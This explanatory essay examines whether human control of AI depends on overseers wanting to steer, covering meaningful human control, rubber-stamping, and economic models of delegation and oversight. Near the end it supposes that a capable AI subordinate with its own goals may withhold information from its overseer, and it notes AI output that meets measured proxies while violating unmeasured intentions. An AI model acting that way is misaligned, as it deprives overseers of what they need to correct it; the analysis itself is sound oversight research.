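# Does Human Control of AI Depend on People Wanting to Steer?

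## What does it take to be in control of an AI system?

Human control of AI is people's ability to decide what AI systems do and, through them, what happens in the world. Lawmakers and companies usually try to secure it by giving someone a power, such as a veto or an off switch. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines this provision. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and engineers disagree about what a person needs besides such a power to be in control.

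Suppose a university uses an AI tool to assess applications and recommend whom to admit. An admissions officer is the overseer, the person responsible for checking the system and intervening when needed. She may reject any recommendation, and the university will honour her decision. She approves every recommendation that season.

Her record alone does not show whether she was in control. She may have read each file, formed her own view and found that the tool was right every time, or she may have been rubber-stamping, that is, approving proposals without forming an independent judgement of them. The record would be the same either way, but only a careful reader would have stopped a bad recommendation. In both cases she had formal control, a recognised right or technical means to decide, veto, correct or stop. Only in the first did she also have effective control, which is influence that makes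 outcomes follow what a person or group decides (economists call a close relative "real authority").

Controlling the tool is also different from controlling the result. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that most writing on loss of control concerns people's inability to constrain an AI system, whereas people ultimately care about outcomes such as a reliable supply of food. If applicants learned to write for the tool, the university could control it completely and still admit a class it did not want. The university could also know little about how the tool works and still control admissions by interviewing every shortlisted candidate. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to control where the flock goes without directing each sheep.

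### Meaningful human control

Policymakers usually call control that is more than formal "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive was arguably the first official reference to the idea, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). It required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025). They add that the sides have not agreed on a definition, and that the United States objects to the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

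In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. That same week the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

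The most influential account of meaningful human control comes from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to help someone in the street but cannot make himself go out fails the first requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

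Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. As with the admissions officer, the test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. Their example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error but had learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Its good results depended on a coincidence, and so would any human decision that relied on it.

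The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be acting at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The condition is not met if no single person has both kinds of understanding, which can happen even when everyone does roughly what their job requires. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

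The people and the machine together have to track reasons; *Meaningful human control* (2021) makes this explicit by applying the condition to "a human-AI system". If the admissions officer's tool takes no account of a family bereavement in an applicant's final school year, she and the tool together still can, provided she reads the file and corrects the result. Once she approves everything, the two together respond only to the reasons the tool responds to.

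The account is permissive in some respects. The reasons may belong to designers or legislators, so a system can be under meaningful human control without an operator. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack also satisfies both conditions, and so is in control even though the attack is a crime. The account is less clear about whether control requires motivation. The formal statement of tracing mentions only understanding, so it does not exclude a commander who understands everything but doesn't care enough to act. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the condition as requiring people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes. There is a separate dispute over whether willingness is part of the concept of control itself.

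AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps without asking, make the two conditions harder to meet. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use an existing distinction between reasons close to an action (brake now) and the wider plans and values behind it (get home safely rather than quickly). A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the first kind and miss the second. Their main example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviews every message, she loses the benefit of having the agent; if she looks only at overall patterns, she won't catch breaches of confidence before they happen. They propose that she decide beforehand which rules and values the agent should follow and when it must refer matters to her, then inspect its work afterwards and revise the rules. They warn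 that even then such a role may be "merely formally assigned". Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, which is that nobody has settled what duties a personal assistant of this kind has, so it is unclear which reasons it ought to track.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control, without reference to moral responsibility, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, or controls winning an honest lottery, because no method achieves it reliably. The one who sets the goal may be a person, a company or a looser group such as a research community. Chin and colleagues call whatever it uses to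 reach the goal its system, which can consist largely of people.

They express the idea as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it. Someone is in control of a goal *g* if they have a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. Someone is in control in general if *f* returns "yes" for every pairing of goal and system they adopt. So a person can be in control of one goal but not another, even where one is part of the other. The university may be in control of filling its places by September but not of filling them fairly.

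Being in control then has four aspects:

- **Goal-setting.** People must be able to set goals and to replace those that fail or stop serving their purpose. Giving up at the first failed goal counts as a loss of control.
- **A working control loop.** The system must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over. An officer who reads only the tool's summaries has a weak first stage, since she learns about applicants only what the tool passes on.
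- **Requisite variety.** The cyberneticist Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the disturbances it faces. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. An officer who can check twenty files a day lacks it when the tool produces a thousand.
- **Goal alignment.** The goals of the parts must serve the goal of the whole. A delivery company that pays drivers per parcel scanned may find that a driver scans the parcels and keeps them. A university that rewards its officer for speed invites something similar.

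Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. They hold that Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the effective kind. If the owner of a powerful heater sets it never to run at full power, it leaves the room as cold in a blizzard as a weak one would. The distinction also gives a fairly exact account of how a veto can be genuine but useless. The rubber-stamping officer's right to reject adds to what the university could do about a bad recommendation, but not to what it will do, because she would never use it.

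Chin and colleagues' definition is so broad that a missed flight and the collapse of a government both count as a loss of control. They accept that, by this definition, people were losing control of things long before AI, and that an AI system can cause a loss of control without gaining any itself. Anyone using the definition therefore also needs to say who has lost control and at what level, as Chin and colleagues themselves insist.

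### Motivation, standing and capacity

Sterz and colleagues focus more narrowly on the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which together make her morally responsible for what happens, and her intentions must fit the role.

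These conditions can be grouped under three plainer terms. Motivation to steer is the tendency to put effort into forming a view about an outcome and acting on that view. Standing is being recognised as entitled to decide and having enough leverage that others heed the decision. Capacity is the knowledge, skill, time and means to judge a system and change what it does.

| Condition in Sterz and colleagues | What the overseer needs | An example of failure | Nearest term |
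|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | A stop button that does not work, or a workplace that ignores her decisions by default | Standing and capacity |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the remedy | A physician with too little expertise to notice a wrong diagnosis | Capacity |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course and follow it through | A monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders | Capacity, partly motivation |
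| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risk, with suitable regard for everyone affected | An overseer unwilling to make the effort | Motivation |

The match is inexact in several places. Causal power falls under two terms, because an overseer may lack it due to a broken button, which an engineer can fix, or an indifferent employer, which is a political problem. Fitting intentions require more than motivation. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist overseer who overrides the tool whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has plenty of motivation to steer, and in the terms of Chin and colleagues he may well be in control of his own goal, but the university has lost control of its goal through misalignment. Capacity also depends partly on motivation. In their survey of what helps and hinders oversight, Sterz and colleagues list motivation as a support for self-control and epistemic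 access as well as fitting intentions, since a person who does not care will stop paying attention and soon stop knowing what the system is doing.

Their account cannot show by itself that unwilling overseers fail, because it makes fitting intentions part of the definition of effectiveness. They describe their grounds for this as intuitive and allow that other definitions are viable. How much control depends in practice on wanting it is partly an empirical question.

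The claim at issue has two parts. The first is that motivation is necessary, so people control an AI system only while they are disposed to direct its outcomes. A clear case of someone controlling an outcome they have no wish to steer would refute this. The second is that motivation is enough to sustain control. This is plainly false at any single moment, since an eager admissions officer whose rejections have no effect controls nothing. It is more plausible over time. People who want to steer may learn what they need to judge the system, insist on the hours to do it, and fight for their decisions to count, rebuilding their standing and capacity whenever these weaken. That version fails if people who care a great deal about the outcome still lose their skill or leverage.

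## Can people control something they have no wish to steer?

Suppose the admissions officer could spot and reject any bad recommendation but never bothers to. Whether she still controls admissions depends on whether motivation is part of control. If it is, she lost control when she stopped caring, perhaps months before the tool made a mistake. If motivation is only the usual reason people exercise control, she still has control but neglects to use it.

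### Control as readiness to step in

Sterz and colleagues count willingness among their four conditions for effective oversight, so they consider an overseer who won't make the effort as ineffective as one whose stop button is broken. An unwilling overseer who meets the other three conditions is still fully responsible for preventing harm.

*Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2000), provides the starting point for an argument that does not build willingness into a definition. Pettit asked how economists can explain behaviour by self-interest when people mostly act from habit, friendship or politeness. He answered that self-interest can have a "virtual" presence. Someone helps a friend without thinking of his own advantage, but if helping began to harm his interests badly, "alarm bells" would ring and he would start to think about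 them. Self-interest therefore keeps his conduct within limits even on ordinary days, when it plays no part in what he does.

Pettit calls a factor of this kind a standby cause. He illustrates it with a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts do nothing unless something disturbs the ball, so they cannot explain why it is rolling straight. They do explain its resilience, Pettit's term for the fact that it would keep to its line if something knocked it.

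People can control a system while letting it run, as long as they are able and disposed to intervene. This is standby control. A herdsman who lets his cattle wander all day still controls where they go, because he would turn them back if they headed for the road. If he stops caring where they go, he loses this kind of control, even though he has the same horse, skill and view of the field. The cattle may still stay in the field until evening, but only because the grass is good.

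The argument establishes a little less than it seems to, because standby control needs only something that would correct the course, and a fence can do that without wishing for anything. In a person, the source of correction is usually concern about the outcome, but it could also be fear of losing a job. It could even be an arrangement that outlasts the concern. If the herdsman builds a fence and then loses interest, the fence will still hold the cattle, but nobody will move it when the grass runs out.

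The idea also has less support when applied to overseers. Pettit needs the alarm bells to work reliably, which he calls an empirical matter, and he appeals to some two thousand years of political thought in which few people resist temptation. That is good evidence that people attend to their own interests, but not that an officer will attend to the interests of applicants she has never met. Her own interests may even give her a reason not to intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through if they expect to have trouble justifying the change.

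### Power that nobody uses

The opposing view begins from the fact that people keep abilities they are not using. A pianist still has the ability to play when she is asleep or bored with music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes abilities as a kind of power, and a long tradition in philosophy holds that a person has the power to bring something about if she would succeed were she to try, whether or not she wants to try. On this account, the negligent officer has power over admissions because she would succeed in rejecting a bad recommendation if she tried.

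Some definitions of power refer to desire. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose approach *Power and luck* (2012) criticises, defined power as a person's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction that person desires. One might object that an officer with no desires about admissions has no direction in which to change them. A defender of the conditional account can reply that she is already able to get whichever result she might come to want, and that the desire would only determine which result that is.

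Two considerations favour the view that people can control something they have no wish to steer. The first is that we blame people for failing to use their power. If a lifeguard watches a swimmer drown because he can't be bothered to move, people hold him responsible because he could have saved the swimmer. If indifference removed his power, it would also excuse him. The second is that unused power affects the people subject to it. A slave whose master never gives an order still has reason to watch the master's moods. The master's control is what is wrong with the slave's position, even if the master has no wish to use it.

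A well-known problem with the simple conditional is that some people cannot try. The agoraphobic in Fischer and Ravizza's example might well reach the person in the street if he tried, but he can't bring himself to set out, so the conditional wrongly implies that he has the power to help. An obvious fix is to require that the person also be able to try, as Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control roughly does. The agoraphobic then lacks the power to help, but the indifferent officer still has the power to reject, because she could decide to look at the files.

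In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone is unwilling to steer a system or unable to. When a system has run for a long time without visible failures, overseers may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues allow that this could be a failure of self-control or a change in the person's intentions. After approving everything for several years, the officer may not know which of these explains her own behavior.

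The conditional account also needs to specify the circumstances in which the person tries. Peter Morriss, a political theorist, separates ability, which is what someone can do given suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what she can do in her actual conditions. A trained surgeon without an operating theatre has the ability to operate but not the ableness. Keith Dowding thinks the distinction is important for measuring what people are able to do. He also discusses Morriss's warning against the "vehicle fallacy", the mistake of reducing power to the resources that give rise to it, and replies that this need not be a mistake if one measures the resources correctly. A right of veto is such a resource, and counting vetoes measures power poorly unless the count allows for whether they work in their holders' actual circumstances.

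### Four overseers who never intervene

Imagine four universities that use the same tool, each with one overseer. In a season when the tool makes no mistakes, all four overseers approve every recommendation.

- The **checking** overseer reads every file and agrees with the tool each time.
- The **contented** overseer trusts the tool and reads nothing, but would investigate if something seemed wrong.
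- The **indifferent** overseer also reads nothing, and would ignore a warning if one came.
- The **forbidden** overseer reads every file and would gladly correct a mistake, but her dean has ordered her to approve everything, and the software discards any rejection she enters.

| Overseer | Power on the conditional account | Standby control | Effectiveness by the conditions of Sterz and colleagues |
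|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Yes | Yes, and she monitors actively as well | Effective |
| Contented | Yes, if she would know what to look for | Yes, for errors that set off an alarm | Effective if the alarm comes in time |
| Indifferent | Yes | No | Ineffective, but morally responsible |
| Forbidden | Ability but not ableness | No | Ineffective, and not responsible for the result |

The accounts disagree most about the indifferent overseer. The season's records cannot settle the disagreement, just as a film of Pettit's ball rolling straight on a calm day could not show whether the posts would hold.

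The next year the tool begins to misread transcripts from one examination board and recommends rejecting that board's students. The checking overseer notices within a few files. The contented overseer keeps approving the rejections until a school complains, then reopens the cases. The indifferent overseer receives the same complaint and ignores it. The forbidden overseer notices as early as the checking one but can do nothing. The last two universities end up with the same unfair intake, though only the indifferent overseer had the means to correct it.

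The contented overseer has no active wish to steer, yet the outcome eventually follows her judgement. How much she controls depends on the signals that alert her to problems. Pettit lists some that might prompt people to stop and think: a situation is out of the ordinary, they have suffered in one like it before, their peers are doing better, or their own behaviour has begun to drift. An admissions officer could use similar signals, such as applications from an unfamiliar examination board or a sudden change in the pattern of recommendations. If the schools had not complained and the contented overseer had no other signal, her university would have done no better than the indifferent overseer's.

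Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, describes control as more robust the wider the range of circumstances in which a person would keep it. A skilled driver stays in control in bad weather or while tired, conditions in which a weaker driver would lose it. In these terms, the contented overseer has real but narrow control, and better alarms would widen it.

An overseer who is forbidden to block decisions may still be able to do so, depending on how the prohibition is enforced. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which make no difference to the result, from options that are merely unattractive, such as stopping a whole production line for fun. If the software ignores her attempts to block a decision, she has only a pseudo-option. If it accepts them but the dean has threatened to dismiss her for making them, she can still stop a bad decision, so she has power over it under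 the conditional account. Whether she also has standby control depends on how serious an error would have to be before she risked her job. She might, for example, let one unfair rejection pass but step in to stop two hundred.

### Giving up and holding back

Chin and colleagues draw on both ideas without quite reconciling them. Their definition of control as the ability to set and reach goals sounds like the conditional account. Yet they also count giving up as a loss of control, and they classify it as an inability to change goals, in the same broad group as a comatose patient or a deadlocked government, neither of which can set goals. This is odd, because someone who gives up may be perfectly able to choose another goal and try again, but lack the inclination. Here Chin and colleagues are treating motivation as part of control.

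They do not treat every abandoned goal this way. In one of their examples, a job applicant decides after many failures to retire early instead. He has replaced his goal, which they regard as part of being in control. They also allow a decision to do nothing, after which the control loop returns to sensing. So a university could leave student selection to the tool and remain in control, provided it still had a view about the class it wanted and checked whether it was getting it.

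It also matters who lacks the motivation to steer. Nyholm lists several dimensions of control, which different people may hold: whether a thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions, and whether one can understand it, monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. Most of these are abilities, but the first presupposes that somebody has wishes for the thing to follow, and that need not be the person using it. An indifferent admissions officer may work for a university that would replace her after one bad intake, which gives the university a slow sort of standby control that she lacks.

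Nyholm mainly discusses whether control is worth having, which he argues depends on who is controlling whom or what. Self-control may be good in itself, while control over another adult is usually bad in itself. Even where control is good, people can want too much of it. More direct control can also be less safe, and he cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that stops dead on a motorway because a passenger told it to. Nyholm suggests that when an AI system extends a person's or an organisation's own agency, controlling it can count as self-control, and losing control of it resembles getting drunk and losing control of one's car. He is less comfortable with complete control over robots that look and act like people, since it could symbolise control over a person even if the robot has no mind.

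If control is sometimes bad, a person can have good reasons for not wanting to steer. The parents of a grown-up daughter may have enough money and influence to decide where she lives, but think it wrong to do so. Any account of control has to be able to describe such restraint. If people by definition lacked control whenever they had no desire to interfere, the parents would have no control to refrain from using. The conditional account can easily say that they have the power and decline to use it. The standby account can describe their restraint too, as long as there is some point, perhaps a threat to their daughter's life, at which they would act. Pettit expects the point at which alarm bells ring to vary from person to person, and for these parents it is very high. The indifferent overseer differs from them because no error, however bad, would make her step in.

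In one sense, a person controls whatever she could bring about if she chose, even if she has no wish to do so. Formal control is control in this sense, and so is the fuller power of someone who also has the knowledge and means to make a veto work. This is the sense to use in deciding whom to blame, or whether one person is at another's mercy.

Effective control requires motivation, because outcomes follow a person's decisions only if she would make a decision when one was called for. An applicant who wants to know whether anyone will catch a mistake in her file is asking about effective control, and it doesn't help her that the officer could have caught it. But a little motivation can be enough. As the contented overseer shows, it can go years without prompting any action, and it may come from duty or self-interest as easily as from concern for applicants.

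## When does the right to decide stop being the power to decide?

Someone who cares about an outcome may still have good reason not to check the AI's work, because checking takes time and the AI is usually right. Each approval can be sensible even as the veto slowly stops affecting decisions. Economists described this process in companies long before managers supervised AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) use the terms formal and real authority rather than formal and effective control. They observe that shareholders have little control over their boards, and that top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

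### A model of rubber-stamping

In their model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent investigates the options and proposes one. Here, the principal is a person and the agent is an AI system. There are several possible projects, which look identical until somebody investigates them, and at least one is so bad that nobody would choose blindly. The person's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and doing nothing is worth zero.

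She decides how hard to investigate. With probability *E* she learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. Her effort costs her *g*(*E*), which rises more and more steeply. The AI learns the same facts with probability *e* and proposes the project it ranks highest; if it learns nothing, it proposes nothing. Finally, α measures how well their interests agree: the AI's choice is worth α*B* to her on average. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. Her expected payoff is

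*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term covers the cases in which she knows the best project and takes it, whatever the AI proposes. The second covers the cases in which she knows nothing about the projects and the AI proposes one. She could refuse, but she approves it because it is worth something on average and her only safe alternative is to do nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and say that the agent, here the AI, then has real authority.

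Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal can still protect herself if one of the projects would harm her and the agent can show her verifiable evidence. She can withhold approval until the agent has ruled that project out. This works only if she can check the evidence more easily than she could investigate the projects herself.

Her best level of effort is where a little more would cost exactly what it gains, which gives (1 − *e*α)*B* = *g*′(*E*). Knowing the answer gets her *B*, while trusting the AI gets her *e*α*B*, so investigating is worth only the difference. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost function general. If it is *kE*²/2, where *k* stands for how hard she finds it to learn the facts, the best effort is

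*E* = *B*(1 − *e*α)/*k*,

provided this is below 1.

The model needs two adjustments to fit AI oversight. First, Aghion and Tirole's agent may have different interests from the principal, but it never makes an honest mistake. AI systems do, often with no sign of uncertainty, so α must be the chance that a proposal is the one the person would have chosen had she known the facts, whether a mismatch comes from conflicting interests or from error. Second, the formula assumes that both parties investigate at the same time. If she waits for a proposal before investigating, *e* drops out and her effort is *B*(1 − α)/*k*. An overseer who only reviews proposals therefore makes less effort as they get better, regardless of how often the AI produces one.

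### How a veto empties

Suppose that *B* and *k* both equal 1 and that the AI's ability is fixed. The table follows one person through four situations.

| Situation | *e* | α | Her effort *E* | AI proposals she approves without knowing the answer, as a share of all cases | Payoff before effort costs | Payoff after effort costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 15% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
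| Strong AI | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 93% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Strong AI drifts, and she does not notice | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 93% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Strong AI drifts, and she notices | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 49% | 0.75 | 0.62 |

She overrules the weak AI's proposal in 14% of all cases and the strong AI's in about 0.3%, although her power to veto is unchanged. She is also better off with the strong AI. Rubber-stamping is a good use of her time here, because if she kept checking as hard as before, her projects would be slightly better, worth 0.98 on average, but she would be left with only 0.74 after subtracting the effort.

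If an update to the AI lowers α to 0.5 and she carries on as before, her payoff falls from 0.94 to 0.53, and her right to decide now adds only about 0.03 to what she would get with no veto. If she had noticed the change and gone back to checking, she would have received 0.75. But checking takes effort. After subtracting effort, she would get 0.62 if she noticed and 0.52 if she didn't, so the loss from not noticing is about 0.10.

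Whether she would notice depends on how many similar decisions she makes. Even at the lower effort, an admissions officer with a thousand files would learn the right answer in about sixty of them. Previously she would have disagreed with the tool in about three of those sixty. Now she would disagree in about thirty, an increase she could hardly miss if she kept count. A minister who approves an AI-drafted plan only once could not make this comparison.

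Effort also depends directly on how much the person cares. Aghion and Tirole's *B* is a profit, but it can stand for anything the principal gains from a good outcome. Halving it halves her effort, to 0.35 with the weak AI and 0.03 with the strong one. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly finds that when stakes are low or thinking takes a lot of effort, rational people defer to an AI even where their own judgement is better. In the formula, doubling *k* has the same effect as halving *B*, so an outsider who sees only the low effort can't tell an indifferent overseer from an overstretched one.

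She would have to care nearly twelve times as much about the outcome to check the strong AI as hard as she checked the weak one, so a constant wish to steer produces less steering as the AI improves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers approve 97% of individual permission requests from Claude Code, a coding agent, but reject 39% of its plans. The stakes of each decision may partly explain the difference, though plans also leave more room for disagreement.

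### When the overseer is an employee

The principal in this model receives the whole benefit of a good decision. An employed overseer usually doesn't, so the amount of effort that is best for her may not be best for her employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much of a task to delegate and how carefully to verify the result. Her gain from delegating is proportional to how much she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. A very small change in her skill at spotting errors, or in the AI's quality, can therefore make her switch from doing the work herself to handing it over unchecked. The institution may lose from the switch even as she gains, and there may be no gradual decline to warn it.

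An employer can raise the overseer's *B* by paying her for accuracy, but the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this "human-AI contracting paradox", which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon identified. Careful checking earns a bonus only when there is an error to catch. If a given bonus sustains a certain effort when the AI errs once in ten tasks, the employer needs a bonus a hundred times as large to sustain the same effort when it errs once in a thousand.

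Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the submitted work, then whatever the formula, the expected payment needed to sustain any fixed level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The result covers bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers. It does not cover schemes in which the employer plants errors on purpose, because these ensure there are still errors to catch when the AI makes few of its own.

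### What gives a subordinate real authority

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate while the superior keeps formal authority. The most familiar is overload. Suppose a superior has *m* identical subordinates and her cost depends on her total effort. With the cost function used above, she gives each one 1/*m* of the attention she would give a single subordinate. A person supervising ten copies of the weak AI would know the right answer in 7% of each copy's cases instead of 70%. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents that one expert can reliably oversee as an open design question.

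More accurate review does not necessarily make up for higher volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI speeds up development. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but it still makes 50% more harmful approvals than before.

In Aghion and Tirole's account, overloading a manager encourages her staff to show more initiative, because they expect her to overrule them less often. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that the best organisations always overload their managers somewhat, as a credible promise not to interfere. This benefit largely disappears when the subordinate is an AI, because the prospect of being overruled doesn't make it hold back, at least on the usual assumption that effort is no burden to it. A supervisor who checks it less saves time but gets no extra initiative.

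Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole suppose that the superior investigates after receiving a proposal, and that the project earns nothing meanwhile. Leaving aside interest rates, their condition for approving without any check is α/(1 − α) ≥ *hT*, where *T* is how long the project would stay useful and *h* is the rate at which checking initially yields an answer. If that rate is one an hour and α is 0.6, she should approve unchecked only proposals that would stay useful for up to an hour and a half. If α is 0.95, the limit rises to 19 hours. A countermeasure to a cyberattack may be useful for only minutes, so someone overseeing an AI that responds to such attacks would approve almost everything unchecked, even if she trusted it only moderately.

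A boss with many subordinates may want a reputation for intervening only in important matters, so she lets through minor choices that she knows she would have made differently. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, because she keeps real authority over the important matters. A person who gives an AI agent standing permission for routine steps, and looks closely at the rest, shows similar restraint. But it can become rubber-stamping if the person stops learning which steps are routine. The main benefit of restraint with an AI is the time it saves, rather than the initiative it encourages in a human subordinate.

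Authority also shifts when several people share the benefit of checking. If two reviewers each receive half of *B*, each hopes the other will do the work. With the weak AI from the table, each would learn the right answer 26% of the time, and at least one would know it 45% of the time, compared with 70% for a single reviewer. Even if both cared about the full benefit, at least one would know the answer only 65% of the time. Adding a second reviewer can therefore weaken oversight of an AI's decisions. Aghion and Tirole add that the opposite happens if effort is easy up to some limit and too hard beyond it, because the second person then adds attention that the first could not.

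Superiors also supervise less closely when they can measure performance better. During the 1980s, General Electric's headquarters ran its long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. By the same logic, people will check an AI least on tasks with a clear score, such as code that must pass a set of tests. This is reasonable if the score captures what they want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the danger as output that satisfies measurable proxies but violates an intention that nobody measured.

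Many AI agents act first and answer to people afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call the equivalent arrangement in companies contingent delegation. The subordinate starts a project without approval, and the superior can stop it later at some loss. She will do so only if she expects to gain more than she loses. This is a form of standby control, and it weakens as reversal becomes more disruptive. If an agent's work becomes so entangled with other systems that reversing it would do more harm than any mistake the agent is likely to make, the person keeps the right to stop it but would never use it.

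In the model, a subordinate volunteers information only if it gains more from an informed superior than from getting its own way. This happens only when the superior's favourite project would give the subordinate more than a fraction *e* of what its own favourite would. At *e* = 0.99, the two projects would have to be almost equally good for the subordinate, so a very capable subordinate has little reason to keep its superior informed. Whether this applies to an AI system depends on whether the system has goals of its own to protect.

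Companies can influence how well a subordinate's interests match theirs, for instance through recruitment and training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that organisations which buy commercial AI give up much of this influence, because the vendor has already decided which recommendations the system can produce. In Park's experiments, a version of Meta's Llama model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances called for it after the vendor's alignment training than before. Park also applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction, arguing that a system that sets the options and frames the trade-offs can have real authority even if a manager signs off on every choice.

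### Giving people authority to keep them awake

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) rearrange the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Their principal is an organisation that must give the final say to either a human employee or an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with a probability here called *r*, for reliability, at no extra cost. The employee finds his own favourite option with probability *h*, which depends on his effort. His favourite is worth α*B* to the organisation, and the organisation's best option gives him a fraction β of what his favourite would.

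An employee without the final say gains from his effort only when the AI finds nothing. With the final say, he gains whenever his own choice is better for him than the AI's, so he works at least as hard as he would without it. In Athey and colleagues' simplest case, where effort *h* costs *h*²/2 and his favourite option is worth 1 to him, he chooses an effort of 1 − *r*β with the final say and 1 − *r* without it.

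The table applies their payoff equations to an employee whose choices suit the organisation well (α = 0.9) but who gets only half as much from the organisation's favourite as from his own (β = 0.5). *B* is again 1.

| AI reliability *r* | Effort if the human decides | Organisation's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Organisation's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
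| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

When the AI's reliability is 0.6, the organisation does better to leave the decision to the employee, even though the AI would never choose against the organisation's interests. It would do better still with an AI whose reliability is 0.2, because the employee would work harder and his extra effort would more than make up for the worse AI. The AI should have the final say only when it is very good. (These figures come from Athey and colleagues' underlying equations. The shortcut condition they print for this case swaps the two effort levels and would favour the AI throughout.) The example somewhat favours the human, since it assumes he would find the answer every time if there were no AI.

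Athey and colleagues derive four kinds of AI from this trade-off. A *replacement* AI is good enough to decide alone. An *augmentation* AI advises people whose effort barely falls as the AI improves. An *unreliable* AI has the final say, but the organisation makes it less reliable than it could be so that people keep working. An *antagonistic* AI leaves the decision to people but recommends options they dislike, which gives them a reason to look for something better.

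The last kind shows that effort is not always useful. In an interview with Miller (2020), Athey describes hiring managers who prefer candidates who look like them. An unbiased AI might annoy them into reading every application, but only to argue for the candidates they already favoured. If the organisation lets the AI overrule them instead, decisions become fairer but the managers lose motivation.

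### What the models assume

Both models assume that people choose their effort rationally, an assumption that experiments on attention and skill test. It strengthens the main result in one respect, because the models can explain why people stop using a veto without appealing to laziness or misplaced trust. But it may also make the result too general. Some people check because of duty or pride even when the effort isn't worthwhile, and the models can represent them only as people with a higher *B*.

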